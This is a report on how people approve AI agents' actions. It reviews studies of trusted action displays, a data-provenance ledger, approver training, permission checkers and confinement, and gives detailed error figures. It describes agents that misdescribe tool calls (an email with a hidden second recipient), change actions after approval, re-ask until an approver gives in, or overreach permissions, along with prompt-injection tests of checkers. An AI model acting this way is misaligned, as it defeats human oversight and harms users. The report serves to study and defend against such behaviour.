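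The control group should get a short reminder that harmful requests exist, since such a reminder may have produced most of the benefit of phishing training. Another test a few months later would show whether the effect lasts. At least one seeded request should involve a kind of harm that the course didn't cover, because the Berlin experiments give good reason to doubt that the training would transfer to it.

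### Objections to seeded requests

Seeded requests deceive people while they are trying to work, and staff who feel ambushed may stop trusting whoever runs the tests. How often this would happen with approvers is unknown. But the deception can be limited. An organisation can announce that it uses seeded requests, explain why and who will see the results, and keep only the timing secret. Airport screeners know that artificial threats are part of the job. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, artificial targets changed participants' behaviour even though the participants knew about the targets and their purpose. The researchers had told them because they reasoned that a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists.

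Being open about testing doesn't make every test acceptable. A fake request about someone's redundancy or medical records would make a realistic test but could cause distress. People who use an agent at home should receive seeded requests only if they have chosen to. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, but an employer who ran only one test a week would mostly be rewarding or penalising luck. Extra practice is a fairer response to a low score, and the European Union already requires it for screeners who fall below a threshold.

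The tests could also make people distrust an agent that has done nothing wrong, because the seeded requests appear to come from it. Telling people immediately that a request was a test should limit this distrust. Some loss of trust may be useful, though. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students kept checking carefully after their trust in the aid had recovered.

Approvers who already receive too many requests won't welcome extra ones. One extra request a week should take less than a minute, so reading all the others carefully, as the programme requires, will add more work. An organisation should remove needless requests before it starts training approvers.

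A more serious worry is that tests reward blanket refusal, because every seeded request is harmful. Research on artificial targets and on the *Bad News* game shows that people can drift this way without trying to game the score. Reporting the catch rate and false refusal rate together reveals the drift. The alarming but harmless requests in the practice session also give people a reason not to refuse a request just because it looks alarming. If a team's false refusals rise while its $d'$ stays flat, the trainer should add more harmless examples.

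People may also learn to recognise the tests instead of the danger. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, studied this with 83 professional screeners and 600 images. In about one image in six, the artificial threat looked out of place, for example by lying at a different angle from everything else in the tray. Poor alignment made threats easier to find, but the overall effect was small. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that without this effect, screeners would have missed 12.8% of the artificial threats instead of 11.7%.

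Seeded requests could be easy to recognise if they always named the same invented recipient or arrived on Monday mornings. Trainers can base them on the organisation's own incidents and fit them to the task in progress. They should also retire requests that nearly everybody catches, as Buser and colleagues advise for airport images. A separate team could occasionally write a few tests. If approvers do much worse on those, they have probably learned the trainer's habits.

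An approver who thinks a strange request is probably a test might approve it out of curiosity or not bother to report it. Approvers should therefore refuse and report any strange request without trying to guess whether it is real.

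## What should an approval request show?

A request written by the agent can misdescribe the action that will run. Training can't fix this, because even a reviewer who reads the description perfectly knows only what the agent wrote.

The software around the agent can write a better request than the agent can, since it handles the action itself. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) and *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explain how it could do this. Both borrow from older methods of authorisation. Designers of digital signatures, for example, follow the principle "what you see is what you sign". European payment rules tie a customer's approval code to the amount and payee on the screen, so the code stops working if either changes.

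### Displaying the real action

Applied to agents, the remedy has five steps:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and trusted software that the agent can't control intercepts it before anything happens.
2. The software ignores the agent's description and works out from the call itself what the action would do.
3. It writes the request from what it found, including every recipient, file and amount, and displays it where the agent can't alter it.
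4. It puts the agent's explanation in a separate box labelled as unverified, or leaves it out.
5. If the approver says yes, the software runs the exact action it displayed. If the agent has changed any detail in the meantime, nothing runs.

Kodathala and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent prepares an email that also goes to a hidden second recipient, but its description mentions only the boss, so an approver reading it would see nothing to object to. The trusted version of the description lists both recipients in its title.

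The last step matters because an agent can execute a different action from the one a person approved, even when the display is accurate. Kodathala and colleagues examined software frameworks that developers use to build agents. The action could change after approval in four of the eight frameworks where they could measure this.

The effect of an agent's action is harder to work out than that of a bank transfer. A transfer consists of a payee and an amount, but what a command like `python3 setup.py` does depends on the code in the file. Weng's prototype opens the file and analyses that code. It also tracks which files came from the internet, so it displays a request to run one of them as running downloaded code. If it can't tell what an action would do, it marks the action as uninspectable and asks the approver.

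Kodathala and colleagues send the request to the user's phone rather than the agent's computer. In their tests, the phone had no measurable advantage over a trusted display on the same computer, but they didn't test a computer whose display had been compromised. A phone may still be worth the extra effort when a compromised display is a realistic danger, or when someone will later need proof of who approved a payment.

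### The price of a trusted display

Weng tested the prototype on two public catalogues, one of ways to misuse ordinary programs and one of examples of their normal use. The prototype silently passed 10.0% of the 1,330 risky commands, but marked 87.0% of the 28,798 ordinary ones as uninspectable.

Both figures depend on a list of programs that the prototype trusts. A longer list would reduce approval requests but let more misuse through, while with a shorter one the prototype would ask about almost everything. Michael and Roesner found a similar tension in commercial agents, most of which offer only an AI checker as an alternative to constant requests.

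A breakdown of Weng's results shows how little some of these requests would tell an approver:

| What the prototype did | Risky commands | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the command without asking | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| Asked, and named a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Asked, and marked the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |

Ordinary commands were more likely than risky ones to be marked uninspectable, so the label gives no reason for suspicion. Approvers who saw it all day would probably learn to ignore it, as many people ignore certificate warnings. Naming a danger is more useful, because named dangers were over three times as common among risky commands as among ordinary ones.

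People also seem to respond better to specific warnings. A post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper describes a study in which people ignored a warning that a web page "might harm your computer" but paid attention to a warning that the page would try to steal their bank details.

The 87.0% figure probably overstates the problem for a typical developer. The catalogue covers 6,503 programs, many of them obscure, while a developer mostly uses the same few. An organisation could add those few to the trusted list, but every command in the 10.0% that got through used a trusted program.

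Neither paper tested human approvers, but Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models in that role. The models refused 30% of harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw the trusted display. With the trusted display, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, up from none. Most of those refusals occurred because the test used placeholder text where an email should have contained a report. Without them, the rate would have been about 2%. Even so, a more detailed display gives an approver more to object to, which can delay harmless work.

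It is less clear whether the request should show the agent's explanation. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who believes whatever the agent writes. Attacks on this approver succeeded 54% of the time with the trusted display, and 5% of the time when the explanation was removed. The language models did about equally well with and without the explanation. A sensible compromise is to hide it until the approver clicks on it, which also gives them a chance to decide what the task calls for before reading it.

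### Showing where the data came from

A trusted display of the action would not expose the invoice leak, because every detail of that request is true. Hossain and colleagues designed the Cumulative Consent Ledger for cases like this, in which a series of permitted steps leads to a forbidden result.

The ledger starts with the user's restriction, "summary totals only". As the agent works, trusted software records what it reads and writes, without relying on the agent's account. When the agent selects raw invoice rows and writes report.csv, the software links the file to those rows. When the agent asks to send the file, the software follows the link and adds "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" to the request.

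The approver sees this statement just above the buttons, along with the original restriction, the exact action and the events that support the statement. The approver still has to compare the statement with the restriction, because the ledger doesn't label the action as forbidden. They may also need to open the attachment, because a harmless file of totals calculated from the same rows could have a similar history.

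Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger against three other interfaces. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each interface. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, 960 in total, and half of the requests were harmful.

| Interface | What it showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | $d'$ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16.3 s |
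| Exact action | The description and the tool's exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 s |
| Full log | The exact action, the user's restriction and all events in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33.2 s |

Most of the rise in sensitivity, from about 1.3 with the plain prompt to about 1.8 with the ledger, came from giving people more information. The log and the ledger contained identical facts, so comparing them shows the effect of organising the facts. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests with the ledger than with the log. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the ledger may be no better than the log at preventing harmful approvals. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger.

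The ledger also had no advantage when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a long chain, and that a diagram might work better.

In ordinary work, where harmful requests are rare, the extra reading is harder to justify. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and people perform as they did in the experiment. For every 3,200 or so requests, replacing the plain prompt with the ledger would then stop one more harmful action, add about 15 hours of decision time, and cause about 190 more needless refusals. The actual tradeoff would probably be worse, because people catch a smaller share of harmful requests when they are rare. It could still be a good tradeoff for large payments but a very poor one for temporary files, so the ledger makes most sense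 alongside rules that limit which actions need a request.

The ledger's usefulness also depends on what it records. In a separate test without human participants, the software detected 107 of 120 violations. When the researchers stopped it from checking actions against the user's restriction, it raised more false alarms and detected only 37.5% of violations that built up over several steps, down from 86.2%. This is a good reason to show approvers their own instruction rather than rely on general warnings about sensitive data. When some events were missing from the record and the software blocked whatever it couldn't evaluate, agents completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks.

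### False confidence

A clearer display can make people more confident in a wrong decision. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses websites. In the first, the agent wrote in its log that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two of them.

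For the third study, the researchers built a display to make such errors easier to find. It turned the user's task into a checklist of requirements, listed the agent's assumptions and linked each item to the relevant screenshots. Twelve employees of a technology company judged whether the agent's answers were correct, using the new display for some and the ordinary log for others. Half of the answers were wrong.

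| | Ordinary log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People found errors faster but didn't find more of them. The published averages are consistent with participants accepting 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. In that case, the whole gain in accuracy would come from two right answers that people rejected with the log. The rise in confidence is less certain because, with so few participants, its 95% interval only just excludes zero.

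The checklist may have caused the false confidence. It relied on the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick beside that requirement. Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

The ledger avoids the first problem because the agent doesn't write it. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people's confidence matched their accuracy better with the ledger than with the other interfaces, but every statement they saw was correct. In real use, the software would miss some violations, and the approver would see a reassuring but incomplete history. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should test whether people notice when a statement is wrong.

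*Looks Fine to Me* recommends helping people recognise when the evidence in front of them can't support their conclusion. An approval request could do this by listing information the software lacks, such as where an attachment came from. This would show the approver what to look for, unlike the "uninspectable" label.

### Number matching

Changing how people approve requests can help, as can changing what the requests show. Many organisations send a request to an employee's phone when someone logs in with the employee's password. A thief who has the password can trigger request after request, and the employee may eventually approve one by accident or to make them stop.

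Number matching prevents this by making the employee type a number from the login screen into the phone. An employee who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they can't approve the request by tapping without thinking. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, explains that sending more requests then achieves nothing. CISA recommends the method only as a stopgap for organisations that can't yet use stronger protection against phishing.

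Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, reports that about 1% of Microsoft's users accepted a simple request the first time they received one. In Microsoft's live studies, number matching combined with details of the app and the login location eliminated MFA fatigue attacks. Weinert, who then worked for Microsoft, doesn't say how large the studies were, and the studies don't show how much number matching contributed on its own.

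A similar method, which shows a code on both devices and asks people to tap "approve" if the codes match, works much less well. Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025), in *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, tested it with 65 people, who each answered 24 requests. Participants approved about 97% of genuine logins, but also 49.6% of fraudulent ones. They took about eight seconds on average for both kinds, and longer codes made no difference. Only 41.5% said they always checked the code. People can approve without comparing the codes, whereas typing the number forces them to look at the login screen.

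Copying a code wouldn't protect an agent's approver, because the agent's harmful requests would also come with valid codes. A closer equivalent would have the approver enter the amount or the recipient before seeing it in the request, and the software would go ahead only if the entry matched the real action. This could catch a payment to the wrong account, but not the invoice leak, in which the recipient was correct. It would need testing with real approvers.

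Typing takes effort. In 2025, Microsoft announced that, to reduce friction, people who log in on the same device as their approval app would no longer enter a number and would just answer yes or no. An approver who answers 50 requests a day would face that friction far more often than someone who logs in once or twice a day.

### Limits on repeated requests

An agent that can ask again after every refusal gets many chances to catch the approver at a bad moment. Software by Kodathala and colleagues limits those chances by merging identical requests, showing only one at a time in each session and accepting at most six calls a minute. After three refusals, it stops the agent from asking. These limits seem rare, since none of the seven agent frameworks the researchers could measure restricted repeated requests within a run.

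In one simulation, repeated requests always succeeded when there were no limits, and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time when there were. The simulated approver made mistakes at rates the researchers chose, so these figures don't predict how often real people would give in. They do show that limits reduce the number of chances but don't improve any single decision.

A limit on refusals can also stop an agent that is doing nothing wrong. All 97 harmless tasks in the simulation finished, but they needed fewer than one request each on average. Anthropic's two published figures imply that Claude Code users refuse between 3% and 7% of requests, so in a long session they would reach three refusals after roughly 40 to 100 requests. Many of those refusals may only mean that the user wants the work done differently. It would make more sense to count repeated refusals of the same action.

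Repeated refusals can also be a warning. CISA advises organisations to investigate refused login requests, because they may mean someone has stolen a password. Similarly, if an approver keeps refusing an agent's requests, the organisation could check whether something the agent read has redirected it.

### Making people think before they decide

Some designs make people think about a decision before they can accept an AI system's proposal, which researchers call cognitive forcing. For example, the software might ask people for their own answer before revealing the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which cognitive forcing significantly reduced people's overreliance on AI compared with simply explaining the AI's recommendations. But people tended to perform better with the designs they liked and trusted less, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy demanding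 mental work.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions about an AI's plan, which is closer to what an approver judges. In the experiment, 214 people worked on writing tasks for which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about what the plan assumed, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

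The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, and they didn't increase mental effort. Asking both kinds seemed to be no better and possibly worse, so adding more questions may not make a request more effective. People thought the what-if questions were more helpful, even though they worked less well, so an organisation that asked approvers which design they preferred could choose the less effective one. Satisfaction was also misleading in HAT-Lab, where the people who had missed the attack rated the alert most highly.

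The invoice request could include a question such as "What are you assuming about the contents of report.csv?", which might prompt the approver to open the file. But Ghosh and colleagues studied writing, with no attacker involved, so the effect on approvals could be quite different.

Forcing people to think doesn't always work. In an experiment described in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three kinds of forcing all failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The same review cites five studies of 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A question about report.csv would therefore probably work best next to a link that opens the file at the relevant rows.

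If each question takes 15 seconds to answer, 50 requests a day would take an approver over 12 minutes, and the approver would probably soon start answering without thinking. Changing the wording of the questions might delay this, as changing the look of warnings did for the students installing apps. Asking only when an action can't be undone would be simpler.

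## Which actions should need a person's approval?

Better approval requests take longer to read, so it matters which actions a person has to review. Products decide this in four main ways, and many combine them.

| Arrangement | What happens to a proposed action | What the person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | The agent waits for a yes or no each time | Everything, including trivial actions |
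| Rules set in advance | Software allows it, blocks it or asks, depending on its type | Which types are acceptable, plus whatever the rules send back |
| Automated screening | Another AI model allows or blocks it | What the agent may do, plus any disputed blocks |
| Confinement | It runs, but can reach only certain files, accounts and websites | What the agent may reach, and whether the result is right |

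Requiring a person to approve every action takes a lot of time for what it achieves. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the approver catches 13.6% of harmful requests, as in the earlier example, an approver who spends five seconds on each request will spend about ten hours reading for every harmful action they stop.

### Rules that people set in advance

Setting rules lets a person decide once, without an agent waiting for an answer. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions on errands such as email and a trip to the airport. The assigned tasks required 11 actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

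One group answered a request for every action. For the second group, a model screened the actions beforehand and sent each participant ten, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Every action | Model screening | Standing rules |
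|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach requests that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than action-by-action approval did (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model screening did, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

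Most of the rules only postponed the decision, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Participants also changed their minds about some actions. Before the simulated day, they had said how they wanted the assistant to handle some example actions. When 56 overreach actions they had marked "never" came up as requests, they approved 24.

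It isn't clear why people who had set rules were more lenient. Part of the 66.8% could be a selection effect, because anyone who strongly objected to a category could choose "never" and get no requests about it. But this can't explain why the group blocked less overreach overall, since the blocked total includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already been careful, but the experiment didn't test that.

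Assignment to groups was only partly random. Yan first assigned people at random, then recruited more for the standing-rules group alone to bring its size closer to the others. Among the 94 people assigned at random, the gap between standing rules and action-by-action approval was 25.0 points, so the later recruits didn't create it. However, only 16 of those 94 had standing rules.

The experiment also had no attacker and no real stakes, and every request described its action accurately. If an attacker had disguised the requests, people might have approved more of them, but a "never" rule would still have blocked any action that the software put in the right category. Rules may therefore be more useful than they appeared in this experiment, but only if people are willing to commit to them. For private information, "never" would have blocked both cases of overreach and nothing useful, yet only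 10 of 35 people chose it. People couldn't have known this in advance, and a broad ban can block useful actions.

Yan suggests offering narrower rules. For example, after someone has approved several messages to the same recipient, the software could offer to allow further messages to that recipient but keep asking about new recipients. This seems sensible as long as the earlier approvals weren't rushed.

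### Why more review can make things worse

Sending an extra action to a person seems harmless, because the worst they can do is approve something that would have run anyway. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to show how it could backfire. In the model, the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(r_{\min},\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

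Here $\ell$ is the action's place in the sequence of reviews, $C$ is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring, and $r_{\min}$ is the lowest chance of catching a dangerous action, which Turan sets at 20%. If $C$ is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance falls to 60% by the 45th review and is 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval. A language model scored the risk of each action, and only those above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. With $C$ at 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions for review, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when every action was sent for review.

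The extra requests do damage by moving dangerous ones further back. The reviewer is certain to catch a dangerous request in 20th place, but adding 40 harmless requests ahead of it moves it to 60th place and lowers the chance of catching it to 30%. In this model, adding harmless requests would do no harm if the reviewer could always take the riskiest first and leave the harmless ones to the end, but an agent's requests arrive in the order of its work.

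Turan acknowledges assuming this fatigue rather than measuring it, and recommends studying real reviewers next. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, but Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Two thirds of the actions in the model were dangerous, unlike in ordinary work, so 64% is not a suitable target.

Yan's results don't show the predicted benefit of sending fewer requests. People who answered 10 requests approved slightly more overreach than people who answered 18. Both request counts are small, though, and approval fatigue may take longer to develop.

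Turan's paper also shows how hard it is to agree on which actions are risky. Three versions of a language model, each told to act as a different kind of reviewer, labelled the same 125 actions. The cautious version labelled 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic version labelled 87 safe. Human managers may well disagree too, so an organisation needs to decide how much risk it accepts before it sets a threshold.

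### How Claude Code screens actions

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the current documentation for Claude Code, describes the order of decisions in auto mode. Leaving out some exceptions, it works like this:

1. The software applies the user's own rules. A rule that forbids an action blocks it in every mode.
2. It allows the agent to read files and to edit most files in the project folder.
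3. It sends everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, to the checker. This is a separate model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the contents of files or web pages the agent has read.
4. If the checker blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the person.

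The checker works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, it considers the action again with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic had published these error rates by early April 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
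| Quick stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage spares people many needless blocks but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't given permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

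In August 2026, Anthropic published further results along with its comparison of the checker and human testers. The safety company Apollo Research, working with Anthropic, tested the checker with artificial attacks. The checker's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic also hired, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But even without the checker, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. The checker therefore had almost nothing to stop, so the test shows little about how well it works.

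### Should a person be able to overrule the checker?

When a person reviews only the actions that the checker blocks, harmful actions make up a larger share of what they see. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful and that the checker blocks 83% of harmful actions and 0.4% of harmless ones. Out of every 1,000 actions, it blocks an average of 0.83 harmful ones and about four harmless ones, so about one blocked action in six is harmful. This should make the approver more alert than one who reviews every action.

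But asking the person also lets them undo a correct block. If they refuse only 13.6% of the harmful actions, the combined system stops 0.11 harmful actions per 1,000, compared with 0.83 if every block stands. Having the same person review everything would stop slightly more, 0.136. A more alert approver would do better, but in Yan's experiment people approved 46.1% of the cases of overreach even though the model had flagged every one.

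It therefore makes sense to let the agent look for another way to do the task first, as Claude Code does, and to involve a person only when there isn't one. Anthropic describes a case in which the agent had to set up read-only access to billing data but tried to use a role with full administrative control, and auto mode stopped it. No one had to decide whether to grant full control, because the agent could do the job with less access.

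### What independent tests found

Two independent tests found much higher error rates, using tasks that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission unclear. In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues ran Claude Code on 128 such tasks (*Measuring the Permission Gate*). Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission, partly because 36.8% of all actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the checker doesn't review. Of the actions it did review, the checker missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

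In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks to test newer versions of three products:

| Checker | Unauthorised actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

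None of the three checkers blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention that. A human approver who didn't already know the rules would probably have missed the violations too.

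When the researchers stated the permitted scope in each request, such as whose files the agent could delete, the checkers became much more accurate. Claude Code's checker went from missing 67% of the unauthorised actions to missing 8%, and from blocking 42% of the authorised ones to blocking 2%. The 67% differs from the 54% in the table because the checker judged the same 24 actions again and didn't always give the same answer. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope statements, none proposed an unauthorised action.

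The researchers wrote these statements from the answer key, so they left nothing out. A user writing from memory would forget some limits. Even so, a user who spends a minute stating the limits may prevent more harm than one who reads 50 requests. According to Anthropic, the checker treats a limit such as "don't push" as a reason to block matching actions. But the limit can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation, so any critical limit should also be a formal rule.

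Other errors remained even when the limits were explicit. Codex's checker approved 16 of the 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium risk, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. An organisation has to decide for itself how much minor but unauthorised damage it will tolerate.

Withholding what the agent has read keeps injected instructions away from the checker, but it can also make unauthorised actions harder to detect. For example, a command to cancel a job by number doesn't show whose job it is. In tests of several models with explicit limits, the models missed 60% of unauthorised job cancellations without this information and 4% with it.

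### Limiting what an agent can reach

Confinement works even when nobody recognises a harmful action. An agent that has no access to the customer database can't leak it, even if it follows a hidden instruction or a persuasive request. Willison wants to find a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Restricting an agent's access is difficult because useful work often requires it. Anthropic describes its sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network weakens the isolation. In the invoice example, limiting the agent to approved recipients wouldn't prevent the leak, since the auditor is one of them, but letting the sending step read only a file of totals would.

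Confinement can also make actions reversible. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests approval systems in software that undoes a command when the approval system blocks it. It also tests a version of YoloFS that blocks nothing but holds the agent's file changes until the user has judged the result. The user can then look at what `python3 setup.py` did instead of having to predict what it will do. Sent emails and completed payments can't be reversed this way.

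These findings suggest that fairly few actions should need approval. An action should need it if it is hard to undo, affects something outside the confined area, and is acceptable or not depending on something the person knows and the software doesn't. A first payment to a new supplier meets all three conditions, while running tests on a disposable copy of a project meets none. Some actions, such as publishing a password, should be banned outright because there is no good reason to approve them.

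### From approving to monitoring

Some experienced users have already moved away from approving each step. In a February 2026 report on Claude Code, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that people with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that automatic approval also rose with experience, from about 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750.

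Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users watch and step in when needed. That is plausible, but the increase is only four percentage points, and people interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different design. Turns may also be getting longer. Over three months, the longest 0.1% of turns went from at least about 25 minutes to at least 45. If experienced users set longer tasks, they could interrupt more often per turn without interrupting more often per hour.

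Monitoring suits work that people can reverse. Someone who sees an agent restructuring the wrong part of a program can stop it and restore the old version, and may understand the problem better than they would from a single approval request. Monitoring is a poor safeguard for payments and deletions, which can finish before anyone reacts. It also requires people to keep watching a system that is usually right, and research on complacency suggests they do this badly.

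### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14 requires the companies that provide these systems to design them so that human overseers can understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

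These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). A separate duty on AI literacy, which concerns how well staff understand the AI they use, has applied since 2 February 2025.

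Even then, many approvers will fall outside Articles 14 and 26, which cover only high-risk systems. An agent that ranks job applicants is probably high-risk, but one that edits code or reconciles invoices normally isn't. The articles also don't set a minimum catch rate. An organisation might try to comply by warning its staff about automation bias, but many students in the Berlin experiments on diagnostic aids still showed that bias when they were given only a warning.

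### Who takes the blame?

Critics object that human approval can make a person responsible for decisions they don't really control. After a harmful action, the record shows that a named employee clicked "approve", but it may not show that this was the employee's 80th request of the day, or that they couldn't tell from the screen what the command would do. The company that built the agent and the managers who set the workload can then blame the employee.

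Yan's experiment shows how easily this could happen. About 90% of the overreach that went ahead under standing rules followed a participant's approval, so someone reading a log would attribute nearly all of it to the participants. They also reported feeling highly in control, about as much as people in the other groups, although their arrangement blocked the least overreach. An approver who feels in control is unlikely to complain about the arrangement before something goes wrong.

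Despite this objection, approvers should sometimes be responsible. Someone has to answer for what an agent does, and the user chose the task and may be the only person who knows what it permits. It is fair to blame an approver who approves a payment to an unfamiliar supplier without checking, if the name and amount were on the screen and there was time to make a call, but much less fair to blame one who approved `npm test` when the harmful code was in a file that wasn't mentioned in the request.

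If an organisation's seeded requests show that approvers miss four out of five harmful actions, its managers know that approval provides little protection. If they keep relying on it for large payments, they are more responsible for the next loss than the person who approved the payment. Saving each request, along with the number of requests the approver had already answered that day, would let an investigator judge whether the approver had a reasonable chance of noticing that an action was harmful.
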